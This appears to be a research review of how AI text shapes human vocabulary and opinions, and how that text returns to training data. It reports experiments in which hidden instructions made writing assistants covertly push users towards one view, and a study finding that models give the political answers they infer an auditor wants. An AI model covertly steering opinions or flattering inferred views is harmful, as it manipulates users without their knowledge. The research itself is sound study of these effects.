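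A decline in words like "delve" in abstracts doesn't show that authors stopped using AI or changed their own vocabulary. They could have deleted "delve" from a chatbot's draft, or told the chatbot to avoid it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four specific words, it used them less but didn't drop them completely.

Speech is again the better test. After AI stopped repeating "delve", people's use of the word in speech fell below its old level. If they had said it more often only because AI kept repeating it, their use should have returned to that level. GPT-5's avoidance of the word might have contributed to the fall, but other words that ChatGPT avoided had not become rarer in speech during the first 18 months. The most likely explanation is that some speakers now avoid "delve" because they don't want to sound like a chatbot. There is little direct evidence of this motive.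 *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with the word, but the experiment as a whole was inconclusive.

### What people correct and what they miss

Most AI-typical words have not declined as "delve" has. In podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. Researchers had put "meticulous" and "showcasing" on their lists of such words in early 2024, so being known to specialists was evidently not enough to make a word decline. "Showcasing" did decline in abstracts, perhaps because it is easier to find and remove suspicious words in a draft than to avoid them while speaking.

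Reversals are rare in scientific writing too. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* counted 796 words that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that people were also selective when they edited AI drafts to match their own style. They removed every use of "dive" and "endeavor" but left some other AI-typical words, perhaps because fewer people associate those with AI.

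When people notice a trait, a belief loop can correct it quickly. Users avoid the word, which makes uptake negative, so the loop then works against the trait. Developers can also train the next model to use the word less, as OpenAI did with goblins. But "delve" was unusually easy to notice because it was a rare word that suddenly became common. In the picture game, 97% of participants missed a pattern that the chatbot repeated in every round.

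This kind of correction also doesn't depend on accuracy. "Delve" is a good word, but people seem to have dropped it because it sounds like AI. They could reject a true claim for the same reason, or keep a false one that doesn't sound like AI. The stigma may also be unfair to non-native speakers. Yakura and colleagues point out that chatbots help them write formal English, but that the resulting vocabulary can now make them seem less competent.

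### From words to beliefs

All the podcasts were in English, and their hosts and guests had chosen to speak in public, often about subjects where AI comes up. Some evidence from writing suggests that the change extends to other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while comparison words did not, though journalists may have used AI to write some of that text. The picture game was a single session with English speakers recruited online, and nobody tested whether they still preferred the chatbot's words the next day.

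Even a lasting change in vocabulary would not show a change in belief. Two people can "delve" into the evidence on a vitamin and reach opposite conclusions. The picture game used synonyms so that the choice between them would carry almost no meaning, and participants had no reason to resist using "mug". But people often have reasons to resist a claim, such as something they remember, an opposing argument or loyalty to a political party.

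Anderson and colleagues raise the concern that people could absorb political and social views through repeated exposure, as they may have absorbed words, but did not test it. Yakura told Communications of the ACM that a shift in language can reshape thinking. Neither the podcast data nor the experiment measured what people thought.

Yakura and colleagues argue that their results undermine the assumption, used in the proofs about model collapse, that new human text is independent of earlier models. For most words the dependence looks small, but we can infer little from this about how much people's opinions depend on models, because a reader can forget the wording of a chatbot's answer about vitamins and still believe the answer.

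## Do people adopt the opinions in AI suggestions?

Suppose someone begins a forum post with "I take vitamin D because" and a writing assistant suggests "it strengthens the immune system". The writer may not notice that the suggestion contains an opinion. The conspiracy experiments found that chatbots can change minds when they argue openly. Suggestions, summaries and shared drafts might have a similar influence without open argument, and people may be less on guard against it.

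### Experiments with biased writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant's suggestions favourable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other.

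Independent judges then rated each sentence. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's position. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations towards the favourable assistant's view and 0.19 towards the critical one's, both small effects by the usual standard.

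People's posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as their opinions. Convenience explains part of the difference, since people who finished quickly wrote the posts that leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. The difference matters for a belief loop because a model trained on these posts would learn from the larger shift.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five more topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In it, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, another had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments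 before writing without an assistant.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had surveyed the participants weeks earlier, which allowed them to measure how much each person's opinion changed.

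People who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. In the second experiment, the opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards the AI's, while the control group's did not. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

Few participants noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That phrase covers two qualities, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided might also have agreed. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who shared its opinion.

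### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias in the AI suggestions before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. A model then tried to change participants' minds about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political issues in another. Across 3,208 people, the warnings roughly halved the change in opinion. Telling people which side the model would take made no clear difference.

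The warnings may have prevented more than half of the actual persuasion. The model nearly always argued against a person's starting opinion, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without being persuaded. A warning cannot prevent that part of the change. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found a smaller reduction, 28%, when people read that a chatbot was biased towards the party they opposed.

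The difference may arise because a person in a conversation can tell which arguments came from the chatbot and discount them, while a writer who accepts a suggestion has the argument in their own post, in their own voice. Timing may matter too, and Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion. The second experiment also split its participants among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

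### How a suggestion might change an opinion

People may come to believe what they have written. Someone who has just defended standardised tests might change their opinion to avoid contradicting themselves, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts. Or they might work out what they think from what they wrote, as self-perception theory proposes.

People who read the same kind of argument in the fixed list but wrote without an assistant shifted less, which supports this explanation. A hiring experiment described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* also fits. People used an AI assistant to write about job candidates called John and Jennifer. They offered Jennifer significantly less pay than John when the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, but the gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed confidence and analytical ability. But the writers also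 read those words, so the result doesn't show that writing them was necessary.

About 30% of participants who had an assistant in the first of the 2026 experiments refused every suggestion, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci is less definite in the same article, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants. That could mean only that the average shift remained when the researchers counted them. Any shift in their own opinions would be harder to explain, because their essays contained none of the AI's sentences for them to start believing.

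People can refuse a suggestion and still write about its topic. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had almost four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher.

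Some of this link probably runs in the opposite direction, because the assistant continued whatever a person was writing. Someone already writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, though this total includes suggested text that they accepted.

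Suggestions may also change opinions by bringing some considerations to mind before others. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with a biased assistant, replaying the session to them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Many of the writers had stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and instead asked whether they agreed with the latest suggestion.

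The time people spent on the task is consistent with this. In the 2023 sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that these participants spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly four-minute task evaluating suggestions, time they might otherwise have spent thinking of their own points.

This explanation can account for a change of opinion in someone who accepts none of the suggestions. It explains the results for the fixed list less well, since the list should have brought similar considerations to mind. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. But the list appeared only once, before people began writing, whereas suggestions appeared whenever they paused to think of what to say. A fairer test would show people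 the same arguments at the same pauses without letting them insert the text.

The two explanations also work together. A suggestion can influence what someone writes about, and writing about it can then influence what they think.

Users might instead assume that a suggestion reflects common opinion, since a language model predicts what people are likely to write next. There is little evidence for this. In the 2023 experiment, only 15% of people whose opinion the assistant contradicted said that it lacked knowledge or expertise, but this does not show that the others thought most of the public agreed with it. One writer in the interviews described the suggestions as an "average view" of social media, but gave this as a reason to reject them.

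People who were warned that the assistant was biased shifted their views as much as people who weren't. This also counts against the idea that suggestions work by seeming popular, because someone who knows an assistant is biased has little reason to treat its suggestions as a sample of public opinion. Researchers could test the idea directly by asking writers to estimate what share of the public holds each opinion. If the idea is right, these estimates should shift along with the writers' own views.

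### Search summaries and history lessons

People also encounter AI opinions in text they only read. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans an imitation search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most of the pages included an AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary repeated points from the results below it, so it added no information.

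Attitudes still moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the effect of the 2023 writing assistant. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, though slightly less. Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

In that experiment, the researchers had told GPT-4o to write one-sided summaries. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had GPT-4o summarise two events in US history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments, without asking for a slant. Other summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o instructed to hold liberal or conservative opinions. Each of the 1,912 participants read one kind of summary, then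 answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Source of the summaries | Average opinion afterwards (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries made readers' opinions 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia's did, half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. All the summaries were factually accurate.

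This is some of the most direct evidence that unplanned slant can influence opinion, but it is not strong. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. Smaller groups make an effect harder to detect, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect at all. The comparison also shows only that GPT-4o and Wikipedia left readers with different opinions, not which of the two was closer to neutral.

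The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment with a similar problem. Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from ordinary ChatGPT or from a version with a liberal or conservative bias. In both parties, people who used a biased version leaned further in its direction than people who used ordinary ChatGPT. Because this was the only comparison, the result cannot show whether ordinary ChatGPT changed anyone's views.

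A chatbot's measured slant may depend on who is asking, so researchers cannot calculate its effect on the public from that measurement alone. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked language models which answer to a political question the person asking wanted to hear. When the models had no information about the person, they chose the typical Democratic answer 75% of the time and the typical Republican answer 11% of the time. A standard test may therefore measure how a model answers someone it infers is progressive. If the model gives conservative users more conservative answers, ordinary use could strengthen people's existing opinions without moving the public in one direction.

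Findings on contested political issues may also not apply to factual claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people ended up agreeing with an AI more often when checking facts than when evaluating opinions. Seeing the AI's response also made them hold their views more strongly, especially on factual questions. A claim about what vitamin D does could therefore spread more easily than an opinion about fracking.

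### How long the shifts last

The experiments on writing, search and history all measured opinions in the same session, often within minutes. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* notes the same limit in the University of Washington experiment. Williams-Ceci and colleagues left a gap of weeks in their second experiment, but it came before the writing task, so the experiment shows how far people's opinions moved but not how long the change lasted.

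When people answer a survey a few minutes after writing an essay, their answers may reflect a lasting belief, whatever is still on their minds, or a wish to be consistent with the essay. Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed in questions on unrelated subjects, which made the purpose of the survey harder to guess, but this cannot establish whether people will still hold the same opinions a month later.

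It is hard to predict from open persuasion how long opinions picked up from AI suggestions will last, because most of the effect of open persuasion on political opinions faded within a month, but the fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted. Opinions from suggestions might fade sooner, because there may be no argument to remember. They might also last longer, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have worked them out themselves, and writers often add their own examples to an AI's suggestion.

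Repeated use makes this uncertainty more important. Karell, the senior author of the history study, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that its modest effects could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. Suppose each summary moves a reader by 0.1 points, as in that study, and that a fixed share of the accumulated shift remains when the reader sees the next one. If the share is 40%, the shift levels off at

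0.1 / (1 − 0.4)

or about 0.17 points. If the share is 90%, it levels off at 1 point, a quarter of the whole scale. The calculation assumes that the fiftieth summary has as much influence as the first, which is doubtful, but it shows how much depends on a number that these experiments did not measure.

People may also treat suggestions differently as they get used to them. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they came to trust the assistant and began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Three others found it constantly intrusive, and one of them typed faster to keep suggestions from appearing. Both reactions developed within minutes, so a single session doesn't reliably show how people would respond over a year of use.

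### A trial of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the results show what is possible, not how much present systems shift opinion. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to test what was possible, and judges found that 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported its assigned side. A company or government could evidently use a writing assistant to shift opinions, but an ordinary assistant may be much less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects.

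A weak lean would also be very hard to detect. If an assistant leaned a tenth as strongly as the one in the 2023 experiment, and its influence shrank in proportion, opinions would shift by about 0.02 standard deviations. A simple two-group experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, outlines a six-month trial that would divide 600 to 900 people into three groups. One would get no chatbot, another would use a chatbot freely, and the third would use the same chatbot instructed to present several perspectives. Surveys at the start, after three months and after six would cover eight to ten policy areas and feelings towards political opponents.

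The trial's length and its comparison between the two chatbots are useful, but the trial is too small. With 200 to 300 people in each group, a shift would have to be at least 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the deliberately biased assistant produced in 2023. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would lower that threshold to about 0.14 to 0.17 if initial and final answers had a correlation of 0.8. That might be enough to detect an effect like the one in the history study, but not a much weaker one.

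A larger trial could give everyone the same assistant for a year and vary only its slant. Each participant would get the product's ordinary suggestions, summaries and answers on half of a list of topics, picked at random for them by a computer. On the other topics, they would get a version that the researchers had adjusted until reviewers with opposing views agreed it was balanced. Because each person would be compared with themselves, differences in age, politics or enthusiasm for AI would matter much less.

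The researchers would survey participants' opinions before the trial, every three months during it, and three months after the assistant was removed. They would send the surveys outside the product so that nobody answered with a suggestion still on the screen. Some questions would be factual, to show whether people's answers became more or less accurate. Others would ask people to estimate public opinion, to test whether they assume the suggestions reflect what most people think.

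The trial should also collect people's writing, because later models are trained on it. It could use the method from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), in which 1,501 writers each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposition, then edited an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected that opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which kind they were reading. Repeating this every few months would show whether the opinions in people's AI-assisted writing were moving away from the opinions they held or both were changing together.

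Some participants would hardly use the assistant, and others would also use rival products. If only half of the participants used it enough to be influenced, the average shift in opinion would halve and the trial would need about four times as many people. Companies that run chatbots could recruit that many people most easily, and they could record which suggestions each participant saw. They would need participants' consent, and outside researchers should analyse the results, since the companies have an interest in finding no effect.

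To estimate uptake, researchers could divide the lasting difference in opinion by the difference in slant between the two versions. For example, if the ordinary version leaned 10 points further to one side than the balanced one, and people's opinions still differed by half a point three months after the trial, the estimate would be 0.05.

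## How much human text is already shaped by AI?

Web pages that AI wrote or heavily edited are the easiest thing to count. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted them for the Pew Research Center. They took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots in the Common Crawl archive, dated between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2.

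In July 2026, 10% of pages in the archive showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of the archive's pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, the same as Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites. But only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these may not be typical, since news sites and blogs usually date their pages and shops often don't.

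The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, so its false-positive rate is probably about 1%. That matters little for .com pages, but as many as half of the flagged .edu and .gov pages could be false alarms. For .gov, the detector flagged only five of 669 pages in 2026. The false-positive rate may also have risen since 2021 if people now write more like chatbots, but nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be written by humans to test the detector on.

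A detector misses some AI text too. If it flags a share *f* of pages, wrongly flags a share *q* of human pages and catches a share *s* of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

(*f* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

If a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of AI pages is about 10% if it catches 90% of them, and about 18% if it catches half.

Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors gave the same result for 96% of pages, but mostly because both classed the great majority as human. Pew's figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The overall trend is therefore much more reliable than the result for any single page.

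### A higher estimate from the same archive

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for both false positives and missed AI text in a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages. It estimates false positives from snapshots taken before 2022, and missed AI text from collections whose authorship was known. It concludes that AI had written or edited about 24% of pages by August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

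| Type of site | Pew, early 2021 | Pew, 2026 | *The uneven rise*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Part of the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages arises because the higher estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive. Removing the same share of Pew's pages would raise its estimate from 10% to at most 17%. The detector would have to miss about half of all AI text to account for the rest of the gap. That is possible, especially for lightly edited pages, but the correction for missed text is too large if the test collections were harder for the detector than ordinary web pages.

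Both studies find AI text more common on commercial sites than on university and government sites. *The uneven rise* also finds more of it on sites that few others link to. AI had written or edited 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who samples the web at random.

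### When a person signs a model's framing

Counts of AI-written pages don't measure how far a text still expresses its author's opinion. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, while the other 45 wrote alone. About half of those with access had the chatbot write a large part of the essay. The share of essays that stayed neutral was nearly 70% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

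The researchers conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what they thought. But these people chose to rely on the chatbot, and someone without a firm opinion may be more willing to let it write. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, and satisfied writers have little reason to change a text before posting it.

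The same paper tested AI editing on 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, so the writers had already settled on their arguments. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the essays under several instructions, including one to correct only the grammar. Even under that instruction, the models changed some claims. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. All three models tended to move the essays towards supporting the cars.

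Some of these changes may have been responses to feedback, since the models usually received an expert's comments on each essay's claims and evidence as well as its language. The researchers also measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, but a change of style can also change these numbers. The student's essay shows that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but not how often this happens.

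Suppose a nurse writes a post doubting that vitamin D prevents colds and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. The chatbot's version calls the evidence "promising", but the nurse checks only the spelling before posting it. A crawler then stores the post as a nurse's opinion. If thousands of people use the same model this way, their posts will shift in the same direction, and all of those posts will be hidden synthetic data.

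ICLR, a leading AI conference, forbids reviewers to generate peer reviews with AI, but Pangram's detector classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 meeting as AI-generated. In a comparison of human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 papers, AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper for being unclear. These reviews are public, so a later model could learn from them what scientists supposedly value in a paper.

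### Raters and survey respondents who use AI

Preference data can carry AI influence in the same way if raters ask a chatbot which answer is better. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave an early warning in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that the workers had used AI for 33–46% of the summaries. But they had only 46 summaries, and they chose a task that was slow for people and easy for ChatGPT.

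The newest measurement is far lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and this share did not clearly rise in more than three years. Five percent of the users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

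Surveys give higher numbers partly because they count people instead of answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a large platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but most did so rarely.

The true share on Prolific could be higher than 1%, since about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate. The result may not apply to AI developers' own raters, because comparing two long chatbot answers takes time, and workers used ChatGPT more often in longer tasks.

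Checks on this kind of work are weak. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended answers, but just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the same formats as preference data. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 reviewed cases in which the instructions had banned AI.

Some AI-written text enters datasets even when researchers notice it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept some in their data without marking them. Such answers can end up in models, since 38 of the 100 had collected written answers to train machine-learning systems.

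If AI contributes to only 1% of ratings, it will hardly change a model directly. For example, if people are evenly split between two answers and a chatbot always picks the first, support for the first answer would rise from 50% to 50.5%. Raters who work unaided but have come to prefer a chatbot's style or opinions could have a much larger effect, which these studies did not measure.

### What filters miss

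A detector can remove much of the AI text in a collection. If AI wrote 24% of the pages, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly removed 1% of human pages would bring the share down to about 3%. If it caught only half, the share would be about 14%. Velutharambath and colleagues' review of earlier research found that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text, and that detectors trained on purely human and purely AI text work poorly on text that mixes the two. The AI text left after filtering is therefore likely to include many edited pages, like the nurse's post. Detectors can also do poorly in languages other than English, where one detector tested for *The uneven rise* caught only 15% of AI text.

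Watermarks work differently, because the model adds a hidden pattern as it writes. As Veselovsky and colleagues explain, a watermark slightly alters the odds of each word or part of a word. For example, a secret rule might mark half of the vocabulary at each step, and the model would favour the marked words. Among 400-word texts without a watermark, fewer than one in 20,000 would contain 240 or more marked words by chance. But paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and a watermark identifies only text from models whose developers add one.

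Date cut-offs are more dependable if they use the date a crawler saved the page. A page saved before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT output. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses crawl dates for this kind of guarantee, although they reveal little about when someone wrote the page. Publication dates are riskier because a page may keep its original date after someone updates the text, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes. A cut-off for web pages also doesn't cover post-training. *DatedGPT* warns that example answers written by modern models may contain later knowledge that is hard to detect.

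Developers can instead favour sites they trust, but AI text appears there too. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) found significant AI text in as many as 5% of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concluded that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from, because filters for poor writing let even some gibberish through.

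If someone absorbs a model's view and then writes without AI help, no detector can identify the text as AI-influenced. The text has no watermark, and it may appear on a high-quality website.

Word counts can't isolate AI's influence on human text. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, use of AI-typical words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled between early 2023 and 2026, and em dash use roughly doubled. The early 2023 figures probably rest on few pages, since little of the archive could have been published after ChatGPT's release by then. From late 2023, use of the AI-typical words rose by only about a fifth, though em dash use rose more than 2.5 times.

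These increases combine text that AI wrote with text by people who have picked up its style. Counting words only on pages that a detector classifies as human would not separate the two, because detectors rely partly on that style to identify AI text. They would tend to exclude pages by the people whose writing had changed most.

### From the web to a training mix

The share of AI text on the web can be very different from its share in a training mix. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a collection built from 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. If the pages were spread evenly over those years, about a sixth would come from 2023 and 2024. By the estimates in *The uneven rise*, AI had written or edited roughly 9% of English pages on average in those two years. That would make AI text less than 2% of the collection before filtering, even though its share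 of English pages had reached 33% by August 2026. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) likewise says there is likely little AI text in its own pool of pages, which dates from before 2023.

Filtering then changes the AI share again. Olmo 3's developers used simple rules about language, web addresses and text quality to remove 84.9% of the documents. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the original pages, and the filters kept 15% of human pages but 30% of AI pages because AI pages are tidier. The AI share would rise to 18%. If the filters kept only 7.5% of AI pages, it would fall to about 5%. Developers also add books, scientific papers and code, which can change the share too.

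Developers have mostly disclosed only general information about the AI text in their training data. Apple, for example, says that it filters crawled text for quality, spam and unsafe content. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its model might have learned from them indirectly. It did not say what share of the training data was synthetic.

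Microsoft has been more explicit. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company used no synthetic data when pretraining the model on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that it tried to avoid collecting AI-generated content and to remove any it did collect. This would have taken considerable effort. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says its crawler gathered web pages between February 2024 and December 2025, when the growth rates in *The uneven rise* imply that the AI share of the web rose from about 7% to about 18%.

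The summary also describes how users can influence the model. Microsoft used conversations from its Copilot chatbot in post-training, excluding those of users who had opted out and some other groups. The new model wrote its own answers to users' messages rather than learning to copy Copilot's, and a reward model, a program that scores answers, rated them. Microsoft had trained its reward models partly on Copilot conversations, so habits that people picked up from Copilot could influence the new model even if humans had written all the pretraining text.

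The summary gives the total amount of training text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". It includes no estimate of how much AI text the crawler collected or how much remained after filtering. Companies across the industry rarely publish such figures. The AI researcher Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risk.

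## What do models learn from text that earlier models shaped?

A model trained on AI-shaped text might learn only its style, such as frequent use of "delve", or it might also learn the opinions behind it. Knowing how much of this text there is doesn't tell us which happens. Suppose a forum fills with posts like "I finally started taking vitamin D, so I'm ready for winter". The writers never say that vitamin D prevents colds, but most of them probably believe it. If a model can learn the belief from such posts, a chatbot's opinion can re-enter training data through people who never state it.

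### Beliefs that the text never states

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The models had 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each reaction reflected one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. GPT-4o wrote about 343 reactions for each belief, all to the same situations, and at most 1.2% contained a word that named the belief.

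The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each belief, then gave it a questionnaire written by clinicians. Every question offered six replies, one for each belief. The most important questions covered topics absent from the training text, such as a general description of oneself, a way of coping or an explanation of why something had happened. On these, the models chose the reply matching the belief they were trained on 31–41% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

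The models learned more than a gloomy or cheerful tone. When they chose a reply with the same tone as their training, it matched the exact belief about half the time, whereas it would have matched a third of the time if only tone had mattered. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Some training sentences made the belief almost obvious, so the researchers also trained models on only the half of the sentences from which it was hardest to infer. The overall shift was about 4 points smaller, but it spread just as widely to the other kinds of question.

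The models' behaviour also changed. Models trained on "incapable" reactions could answer about as many factual questions as models trained on "capable" ones. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both groups could answer.

This matters for a belief loop because fact-checks work on explicit statements. A developer can remove the sentence "vitamin D prevents colds" from a training set and still leave in posts that imply the claim without stating it.

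Ordinary web text would probably have a weaker effect than these reactions did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences reported another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in reactions based on a different belief also weakened the effect, and people on the web disagree about most things. The experiment covered only beliefs about oneself, so it is a guess that views on vitamins or politics would spread the same way.

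Models can pick up a preference from descriptions of body language. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about people who gave good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional problems, but whose posture and movements suggested which kind of task they preferred. The model then had to choose between the two kinds of task. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like them, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories.

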